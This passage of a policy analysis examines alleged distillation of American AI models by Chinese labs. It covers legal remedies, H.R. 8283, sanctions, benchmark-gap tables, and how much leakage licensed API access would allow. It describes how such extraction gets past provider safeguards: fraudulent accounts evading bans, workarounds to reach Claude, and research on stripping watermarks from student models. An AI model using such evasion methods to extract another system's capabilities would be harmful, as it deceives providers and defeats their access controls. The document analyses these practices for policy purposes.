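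Winning might not be worth much either. A US court could rule against DeepSeek in its absence, but OpenAI would have to find DeepSeek assets outside China or persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, which no treaty between the two countries obliges it to do. Contract damages also normally compensate for the provider's loss, and the account holders had presumably paid for their tokens. To claim more, OpenAI would have to show how much business it lost because DeepSeek trained on its models' answers, and nobody has measured how much those answers helped.

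### Copyright

US copyright law protects only work with a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt doesn't make the answer copyrightable, although people can own the rights to any of their own work that appears in the answer, and to their edits. A typical ChatGPT solution to a maths problem therefore probably has no copyright owner.

OpenAI doesn't own its models' answers, even if someone else does. Winston & Strawn point out that OpenAI's terms assign any rights it has in an answer to the customer, so if DeepSeek's staff were the customers, they would own the answers they allegedly stole.

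OpenAI has also argued in its defense against the *New York Times* that training on copyrighted articles is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Arguing the opposite against DeepSeek would be awkward. Patents offer no better basis for a claim, since OpenAI is unlikely to have any that cover a model's outputs alone.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The finished answers from OpenAI's models hardly fit this definition, because the company sells them to the public and lets customers publish them.

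Trade secret law fits hidden reasoning much better. OpenAI deliberately withholds that reasoning, and federal law counts misrepresentation as an improper way of getting a secret. But the same law permits reverse engineering, so DeepSeek could reply that it only studied how a product responds to requests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets at all.

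The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) notes in *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”* (2026) that providers would struggle to prove a link between particular outputs and a rival model's abilities. A court might still find that DeepSeek had obtained a secret improperly, but it would have little basis for calculating damages.

### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and lets victims sue. According to Just Security, the law may fit these cases more directly than trade-secret law does, because the accused companies used false credentials to get past access restrictions.

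The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that someone entitled to obtain information from a computer doesn't break this law by using the information for a forbidden purpose. So a company that opened an account honestly and then trained a rival model on the answers probably didn't commit computer fraud, even if it clearly broke the provider's terms. A computer fraud claim is much stronger against someone who returns under a false name after the provider has closed their account.

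Any case against DeepSeek over its conduct in 2024 would therefore depend heavily on how its staff used the aliases the House committee reported. Prosecutors would also have trouble bringing anyone in China to trial.

### The charge of double standards

Many people found it funny when OpenAI complained in January 2025. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* pointed out that OpenAI had gathered huge amounts of other people's work without permission, sometimes against the terms of the sites it came from. OpenAI was now using the same kind of rule against DeepSeek.

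Anthropic faced the same criticism a year later. In September 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its downloading of about 7 million pirated books, according to Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). When Anthropic accused the three Chinese companies in February 2026, Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, said Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

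What each side took makes the comparison look even worse for the American companies. Human authors own the copyright in novels and news articles, and often received nothing. ChatGPT's answers probably have no copyright, and whoever collected them through the API paid for them. If training on the novels is fair, it's hard to see why training on the answers would be theft.

Fudan University also cites two American academic models, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, whose developers used text from OpenAI's models. Nobody in Washington called that a national security threat, but both were research projects, and neither university was selling a rival to ChatGPT.

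American companies build on Chinese models too. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. An Anysphere co-founder acknowledged that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 only after developers found that name in Composer 2's API responses. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that by July other prominent US developers were also building products on Chinese open models. This makes the complaint that China free-rides on American work look one-sided. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit competitors from training on their outputs.

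### The reply: deception and security

Just Security concedes that American companies may have broken websites' terms but argues that the two kinds of conduct differ. The Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access controls. Authors can also sue American companies in American courts, as Anthropic's settlement shows, while American companies have little hope of a remedy against DeepSeek.

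Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, similarly wants Washington to punish industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation alone. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other developer. The White House takes a similar position. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reports that Michael Kratsios praised legitimate distillation when he accused Moonshot in July 2026 of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model. According to Johnson, Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew what Moonshot had done.

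The argument from deception is a good one, because using thousands of false names to get back into a service after being banned is worse than ignoring a website's terms. The argument applies less clearly to DeepSeek in 2024, since the committee alleged the use of only dozens of accounts.

The security argument is that capabilities taken from American models may end up in the Chinese military. Just Security cites dozens of procurement contracts for military systems built on DeepSeek's models. But those systems would be just as worrying if DeepSeek had developed every part of its models itself. People who object to China having the capability would also have to oppose openly licensed sales of outputs to DeepSeek, which people who object only to fraud could accept.

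### The White House memo and H.R. 8283

Kratsios's memo of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, committed the administration to sharing information about distillation campaigns with American companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them and exploring "a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo imposed no penalties. Kratsios also acknowledged in it that the distilled models don't match the originals' full performance, as Asia Times reported. The State Department's cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax went out the next day, along with a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

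Congress was considering penalties at the same time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill-tracking page. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The person making the requests must also have done at least one of the following:

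- evaded the owner's access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
- used fraudulent or unauthorized credentials
- broken terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs

A company that bought access under its own name and then trained on the answers would therefore count as an attacker, even though it had deceived nobody. Officials could infer its purpose from the volume of requests, coordination between accounts, or timing that matched the development of another model. They wouldn't need the company's training records or an estimate of how much it gained.

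The bill would require the State Department to identify attackers within 180 days and publish a list of those active in the past year. Several agencies would then vote on whether to put them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. That vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment. The president could also freeze attackers' property in the United States. Under the original text, DeepSeek's alleged collection in 2024 would be too old for the public list or the vote, but the president could still freeze the company's property for it.

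Critics cited in 何's report from Taiwan, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), object that the definition relies too heavily on private terms of service, which differ between companies and change often. They want it to require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic extraction, and they want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. The objection to relying on terms of service is serious, because an AI company could widen the scope of federal sanctions just by rewriting its terms. The practical effect might be small, since the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect very few additional people and companies (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

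The bill apparently hadn't become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. 虎嗅网 reported in early July that the House had passed it, but probably confused this with the committee vote, the only approval 何 mentioned later that month. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill to have the government write guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

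### Sanctions, Chengdu and China's threat

The administration can already put DeepSeek on the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that in 2025 a committee of US agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over "theft". By mid-October, Washington had still not listed any of the companies over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu, now Z.ai, had been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military.

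US Commerce Department officials also raised distillation with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July, and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against any cases that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne. This offer obliged China to do little. Fudan University had noted in May that there was no clear legal precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property, so Chinese officials could easily conclude that it doesn't.

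China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures in September, but it also offered "constructive and professional discussions", according to Xinhua. In Just Security's view, the most damaging option would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, because the United States can barely process its own heavy rare earths. American AI companies sell so little in China that Beijing couldn't do much to them directly. The threat gives Washington a reason to be cautious regardless of how strong the evidence is.

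### What a provider can recover

A provider can close a customer's account, but it can't take back the answers it has already sent. A US court could order DeepSeek to delete those answers and stop using any model trained on them, but nobody outside the company could easily check whether it had complied.

Even full compliance would come too late for V3 and R1, because DeepSeek published their weights and people around the world have copies. An American company that hosts R1 would be easier to sue than DeepSeek, but OpenAI would first have to show that the model contains something OpenAI owns or had kept secret. Other Chinese developers can also learn from the published models and research, and Just Security warns that sanctions on named companies can't easily stop this.

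Sanctions could still make future campaigns riskier, especially for a company that needs American chips. But so far, providers' defences seem to have hurt the Chinese developers more than the law has. Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one of the anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

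A provider would be more likely to get compensation if it knew who the customer was and the customer had assets within reach of a court. Even then, the provider couldn't remove what the customer's model had already learned.

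## How much of China's progress distillation explains

Sanctions over distillation make more sense if Chinese developers couldn't keep up without outputs from American models. That is a much bigger claim than the claim that they collected those outputs, and informed people disagree about it.

US officials make the strongest claims about distillation's role in China's progress. The agencies behind September's advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

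Other views fall in between. Anthropic says Chinese progress depends on extracted capabilities "in significant part", which could mean anything from a fifth to four fifths. Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main factor, and that several others matter at least as much. Lambert thinks it helps most when a developer enters a new area and matters less as the role of reinforcement learning (RL) grows.

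Most of these positions are compatible, since distillation can be a significant factor without being the main one. The conflict is over whether it is the "main reason". None of these people has quantified distillation's contribution, in benchmark points or in months, and Toner said that public information doesn't show how large it is.

CNAS argues indirectly that these capable firms, competing in a cutthroat market, would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if they distilled on this scale without benefiting. That is probably right, but the answers are so cheap to collect that even a small benefit would justify the effort. CNAS also notes that China's industry for expert-written data and RL environments is underdeveloped, so its developers may get such material from American models instead. This is better evidence that they depend on American models, though they could also generate much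 of the material with their own.

### How common distillation is in China

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Its review, carried by AsiaOne in November 2026, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Chinese companies have built software to automate it and employ specialists to prepare the training material. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instructions to distill American models.

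Some examples are ordinary. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems.

The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but these examples can't explain how China's best models caught up. By February 2026, GPT-4o was nearly two years old and far weaker than the leading Chinese models. Using GPT-4o to train a small model saves money and effort, but it doesn't give a developer the newest skills of the best American model.

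### The gap in points and months

Analysts often measure the gap between Chinese and American models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A chart of the index in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank report from October 2026, shows the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 behind in November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 158.

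The table below includes more dates, because the fall from 26 points to 3 misleadingly suggests that China caught up when R1 came out. It uses the scores that Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026, which differ slightly from those in the chart. The last column gives the age of the oldest American model in the data that outscored the Chinese one.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Age of the first better American model |
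|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2023 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Qwen-14B, 112.6 | 13.6 | 6 months |
| 7 May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 | DeepSeek-V2, 124.6 | 3.0 | 14 months |
| 26 December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | 9.6 | 3 months |
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 | 1 month |
| 25 July 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 2.7 | 3 months |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 7.0 | 7 months |
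| 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 | 5 months |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 months |

China's gap with the American frontier grew in points between May 2024 and July 2026 but shrank from 14 months to 4. This is because the American frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 a year before that. A three-point gap used to equal half a year of progress and now equals less than three months.

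China has roughly kept pace with a faster-improving leader since 2024, but it hasn't steadily closed the gap in points. Distillation might partly explain how it kept pace. The gap between DeepSeek's best model and the frontier grew from 3.0 points in May 2024 to 7.3 in August 2026.

Estimates of the lag vary with how it is measured. Epoch AI, counting the lag differently and using data up to December 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to coding and agent tasks.

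News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported 2.7% in April 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9% for May and 6% for June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%, "the lowest on record". These figures come from different measures, so they don't show a trend, and the difference between 2.7% in April and 9% in May doesn't mean the gap tripled.

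By late November the outlook had changed again. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could cause Chinese models to fall as much as nine months behind.

### Does the timing fit?

The US agencies say the distillation campaigns have been running since at least late 2024. DeepSeek-V2 was already within about three points of the frontier in May 2024, so campaigns that began then or later in the year can't have caused the first narrowing of the gap. The timing isn't conclusive, because "at least" allows for an earlier start, the web already contained plenty of ChatGPT text, and V2's score is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of about 119 to 127.

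The gap then narrowed by 6.6 points in the 25 days between V3 and R1. The two models share a base model, so the difference came from post-training. R1-Zero nearly matched R1 in mathematics through reinforcement learning without examples from a teacher model, which makes this the best-documented case of progress that didn't need distillation.

The gains in summer 2026 fit the accusation much better. DeepSeek's best score rose from 149.2 in April to 155.2 in mid-August, and Anthropic attributed to the company over 12 million exchanges that took place in two weeks of July. Moonshot's best score rose by 6.3 points between April and July, and Anthropic alleged 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July. The best score among released American models rose by less than one point between late April and mid-July.

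But other things changed that summer too. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Scaling01 also suspects that American labs were holding back their strongest models. Claude Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot must have done most of the pretraining before it could get any Fable output. This is consistent with the agencies' accusation that Moonshot used Fable data in supervised fine-tuning and RL, as reported by Caixin Global.

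The agencies also accused Moonshot of training its earlier Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's output. K2 scored 140.6 on the ECI when it came out, 11 points higher than any version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o's answers may well have helped with particular tasks, but copying a much weaker model can't explain most of K2's ability.

### What uneven skills suggest

If developers copy selected skills, their models should be strong in those skills and weaker elsewhere. US government tests do show uneven performance. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July.

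| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, competition maths | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| PortBench, translating programs between languages | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private, abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | not given |

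On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were about two months old, but on CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's, so if V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

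CNAS considers a similar pattern and concludes that it can't identify the cause. Science and coding skills may be easier to extract than abstract reasoning, but a company with limited resources would also work on useful skills first. Part of the pattern is also a ceiling effect, because a maths contest can't show how far apart models are when they all score above 95%.

PortBench and the ARC puzzles aren't public, so a developer can't train towards them directly. This could explain the wide gaps on both tests without any distillation. It doesn't explain the results on the hacking puzzles, which are public.

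The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes a more specific sign of distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers should be unusually weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

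This idea is clever because it predicts which skill should be missing, but K3 is also far behind in maths, which no safety filter blocks. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. GLM-5.2 also counts against the theory. Anthropic has accused its developer of distilling Claude too, but CAISI found its hacking skills comparable to those of a four-month-old Claude model, so it was no further behind in hacking than overall. K3's weakness in hacking may mean that the hardest tasks need more computing power, or that Moonshot didn't train for them.

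### Other explanations

**Efficiency.** DeepSeek has published many of the methods that let it train and run models cheaply. *The Open Weight Advantage* argues that the chip shortage forced Chinese labs to find better algorithms. CAISI's cost comparison gives this some support. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

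A model's architecture largely determines its running cost, and a developer can't learn a rival's architecture from its API answers. DeepSeek's low costs are therefore fairly good evidence of its own engineering, unless it was selling V4 at very low margins. But an efficient company can also distill, and one of the main uses of distillation is to get high scores from a small model.

Chinese companies have had more computing power than the export rules were meant to allow, through smuggling and the use of chips abroad. When Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, he also alleged that it had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls cover. If both accusations are true, Moonshot's K3 benefited from both American model outputs and American chips, and how much each contributed can't be determined from its score.

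Toner calls Chinese AI scientists and engineers innovative and warns against basing policy on the assumption that their advances come only from theft. Know-how also spreads, legally or illegally, when researchers change employers, and API safeguards can't stop that.

*Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a Chinese AI sector organised around open development and rapid deployment. Developers who publish their weights and methods save one another a lot of work. Openness also makes distillation harder to measure. If one company distills Claude and releases the resulting model, a second can train on that model without sending Anthropic any requests. The second company's progress then depends partly on Claude, but won't appear in any provider's count of distillation requests.

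Labs that follow also have an easier job than labs that lead. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, for example, everyone else knew the approach was worth trying. This may help explain how China stays close to the United States with much less money. The Next Web reported Stanford figures of $285.9 billion in private AI investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out government support.

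### The experiment that would settle it

To measure distillation's contribution, someone would have to train the same Chinese base model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. The effect would be

$$E = S(D + X) - S(D + R)$$

where $S$ is the finished model's score, $D$ is the data common to both runs, $X$ is the distilled data and $R$ is whatever the developer would have used instead. If $E$ came to 3 points on the ECI, distillation would be worth about two and a half months at the American frontier's current pace.

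The choice of $R$ could change the answer a lot. If $R$ is nothing, the experiment compares the distilled data with no data at all. But a company that couldn't use Claude would probably use its own previous model, or another Chinese company's. Policymakers need to know how much worse that substitute would be.

Outside analysts can't run the experiment because they lack the developer's base model and both sets of data. CNAS adds that the distilled data is scattered across several American providers, and cites an Epoch AI projection that the cost of the training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Published weights don't solve this, because a released model comes from only one of the two runs.

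DeepSeek could run a smaller version of the experiment by repeating only the post-training, since it knows which data it used. An American provider could run a partial test. Anthropic, for example, has logs of the exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek, so it could train one copy of an open base model on Claude's answers and another on the best Chinese open model's answers to the same prompts, then compare the two. This would show how much better Claude's answers were as training data, but not which of them DeepSeek kept.

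Even the full experiment might not justify calling distillation the "main reason", because distilled reasoning traces can also make RL more effective. Suppose a model scores 140 with neither distillation nor heavy RL, 143 with either one alone and 152 with both (these numbers are invented). Removing distillation would lower the score by 9 of the 12 points gained, and so would removing heavy RL. Each would then appear to explain three quarters of the progress. The shares add up to more than 100% because both include the 6 points that come from combining the two.

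A rough natural experiment began in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards against distillation. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models keep up, those models should fall clearly further behind during 2027. But the US government announced further limits on chip sales to China on 16 November, which could also cause a slowdown. And if Chinese models keep pace, their developers may have found another way to get the outputs of American models.

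### Does distillation replace chips?

How much of China's progress comes from distillation affects how well chip export controls work. CNAS argues that distillation saves Chinese developers scarce computing power because American data centres generate the text they train on. Anthropic says distillation undermines the controls, but also argues that the controls limit distillation, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips.

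The direct effects are small either way. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about a third as much computing to generate a token as to train on one. A model of V3's size could therefore generate 6.4 billion tokens, the estimated size of R1's fine-tuning dataset, with about 0.01% of the computing used for V3's pretraining. Training on them would take about 0.04%. For the 325 billion tokens at the top of the range for MiniMax, generation would take about 0.7% and training about 2.2%. Generation uses chips less efficiently than training, but even if it were ten times less efficient, its share would rise only to about 7%.

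The indirect effects are much larger. A developer that distills can skip some of the failed experiments and RL that went into building the teacher model. But it still needs chips to pretrain a base model that can use the teacher's answers, and to run RL afterwards.

One way to combine these effects is to treat distillation as a multiplier:

$$C_{\text{effective}} = k \times C$$

Here $C$ is a developer's computing power, and $k$ is the factor by which distillation multiplies its effect. If an American lab has 10 units and a Chinese lab has 3, a $k$ of 3 gives the Chinese lab the equivalent of 9, which badly weakens the controls. But if tighter controls then halve the Chinese lab's chips, its effective computing power also halves, to 4.5. So distillation can undermine existing controls without making further ones pointless, which is why Anthropic's two statements can both be true.

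The multiplier probably shrinks as a student model approaches its teacher, because there is less left to learn. If so, distillation would help a country that is behind stay close much more than it would help it take the lead, and taking the lead would still require the chips.

If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, preventing it through APIs should slow that progress, and the success of R1 and its successors is weak evidence about whether export controls on chips have failed. If distillation is a minor factor, Chinese developers have kept up through better engineering, smuggled chips or both. To the extent that smuggling is the reason, the controls need stricter enforcement. To the extent that it is better engineering, the controls delay China less than their supporters hoped, and blocking API access would do little to lengthen the delay.

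Chinese executives' statements suggest that distillation hasn't removed their need for chips. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that in January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said China had only a slim chance of catching up and cited the export controls as a constraint. One analyst suspected they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips. But Kyle Chan, who wasn't trying to buy chips, told the House Select Committee on China in April that a lack of computing power was holding Chinese labs back, especially start-ups.

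Developers also need chips to run a model for customers, however they trained it. Distillation helps here mainly by producing smaller models that need fewer chips for each answer. Beijing is promoting this use of distillation for its factories.

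## What selling API access to a rival state would leak

DeepSeek's staff allegedly used OpenAI's models under other names, and lost access whenever OpenAI found one of their accounts. A government or company that leads in AI could instead sell metered access to a rival state openly, under a licence.

Under a licence, the seller would know who the buyer was, and could log every exchange and write conditions into the contract. But the buyer could also get far more text, because it would no longer have to spread its requests over thousands of accounts and replace banned ones. A licence might also serve a country's hospitals, banks, factories and ministries, whereas a covert campaign supplies training data for one company's models.

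The state could also pool the answers. If 500 licensed organisations each handed over 13 million tokens a month, they would together supply 6.5 billion, about the size of the dataset DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. Each organisation's share would cost about $195 a month at the Sonnet price of $15 per million tokens, and no single share would look unusual. CNAS points out that Chinese developers can distill from one another's models, so pooling can also happen without a government order.

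### Marginal leakage

Chinese companies already get a lot of output from American models without a licence, so the total that leaks under a licence is the wrong number to look at. The useful number is the marginal leakage, which is what leaks under a licence minus what would leak anyway through covert access:

$$M = (L + C_1) - C_0$$

Here $L$ is the leakage through the licence, $C_1$ is the covert leakage that continues alongside it, and $C_0$ is the covert leakage if the seller refuses. $M$ could be negative if a licence drew enough traffic away from resellers.

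$C_0$ was large in the summer of 2026. DeepSeek's accounts alone would have received 240 to 650 billion tokens a month from Claude, based on the rate Anthropic reported for two weeks in July and the earlier estimate of tokens per exchange. A licence that put another 10 billion tokens a month into training would have added 1.5 to 4% to that. But if safeguards cut the covert flow by 99%, those 10 billion tokens would be 1.5 to 4 times the remaining covert flow. So a licence adds more leakage as providers get better at blocking.

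These are amounts of text, and the rival's models don't improve in proportion to them. It's also unclear how far a licence would reduce covert access. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, cites reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude. The *Financial Times*' sources said that Ant had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, "through workarounds", according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Companies that only want a good coding tool would probably prefer a legal contract, and the resellers would lose those customers. A developer that wants training data would have little reason to switch if the licence forbade training.

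### An illustration with a monthly allowance

Suppose a licence allows 1 trillion output tokens a month. At $15 per million, the buyer would pay $15 million. This is a modest amount of text for a large country, about 0.4% of what OpenAI's API was handling in October 2025. The buyer diverts a share $d$ of its allowance $A$ to training, so the time it needs to collect a dataset of $S$ tokens is

$$t = \frac{S}{dA}$$

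The allowance and the shares are invented. The dataset sizes are the estimates from earlier sections.

| Share diverted to training | Tokens diverted per month | Time to match *s1* (10 million tokens) | Time to match R1's fine-tuning data (6.4 billion) | Time to match the top estimate for MiniMax (325 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 billion | 7 hours | 6.4 months | 27 years |
| 1% | 10 billion | 43 minutes | 19 days | 2.7 years |
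| 10% | 100 billion | 4 minutes | 2 days | 3 months |

If the buyer keeps only one answer in four after filtering, collecting the text takes four times as long. Even then, a buyer that diverts 1% has as much text as R1's fine-tuning data in two and a half months, and from then on the cap no longer protects the seller against a training run of that kind.

The seller could lower the cap, but it would have to allow only about 5.3 billion tokens a month to make a buyer that diverts 10% of them to training wait a full year for 6.4 billion. That would leave almost nothing to sell, since the buyer would pay $80,000 a month instead of $15 million. The buyer could still collect a dataset the size of *s1*'s in about 14 hours.

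Caps might work better for long agent tasks. If the record of one task takes 10 million tokens, 10,000 records take 100 billion, and a buyer that diverts 1% of its tokens would need ten months to collect them. By then the records would come from an old model, unless the seller had replaced it.

### The terms a seller can set

A licence for selling API access could be modelled on the rules for chip exports. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. The chips must go to non-military users, the recipient must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list any remote users that are in China or have a Chinese parent company.

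The age of the model probably matters more than any other term. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes pegging the quality of exported chips to that of the chips China makes itself, and capping the quantity. A seller of API access could likewise offer a model only a little better than the buyer's own best. As a rough guide, the licensed model's lead over the buyer's best model is

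$$\text{lead} = g\,(b - a)$$

where $g$ is the pace of progress at the frontier, $b$ is how many months the buyer is behind and $a$ is the age of the licensed model in months. The American frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the buyer is five months behind, the newest model is about 6 points ahead of the buyer's best, a three-month-old model about 2 points ahead, and a five-month-old model isn't ahead at all.

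The buyer would learn little overall from a five-month-old model, but it would also have little reason to pay for one when it has an equally good domestic model. Even so, an American model that matches DeepSeek V4 on average could still have a skill worth copying. V4, for example, was close to GPT-5.5 in competition maths but far behind in hacking puzzles, so the seller would have to compare the models skill by skill.

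Hiding the model's reasoning reduces what a student model can learn, though OpenAI's tests showed that a round of reinforcement learning can recover some of the loss. This condition of sale is easy to apply, since OpenAI and Anthropic already hide reasoning from all their customers.

Limiting the permitted tasks could reduce leakage much more. A student model mainly learns the skills that its developer's questions cover, so a licence restricted to summarising patients' notes would leak very little skill in mathematics. The seller could also refuse requests to grade another model's answers, write training problems or work on AI software. Excluding coding would make a licence fairly safe but far less attractive, because coding is among the most useful capabilities both to buy and to copy.

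By naming the permitted users, the seller can admit a hospital and keep out DeepSeek. This is less effective against a state that wants to pool the answers those users receive, because the hospital may be forced to hand them over. Anthropic argues more generally in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that the law can compel Chinese firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate.

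The seller can check its own logs to see what the buyer asked and received. To find out whether the buyer trained on the answers, inspectors would need to search the buyer's data centres, which a rival state is unlikely to allow. Even if it did, the buyer could hide the answers, because a few billion tokens of text fit on a single drive.

A watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices, could help detect distillation. Readers don't notice it, but a program can detect it, sometimes even in a student model trained on the text. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the US government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A seller could give each licensee its own pattern, then test the country's published models for it. But Cheung also describes work by researchers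 with military ties on removing watermarks from a student while keeping what it learned, and the seller can't test a model the buyer never releases.

### What a cut-off can and can't stop

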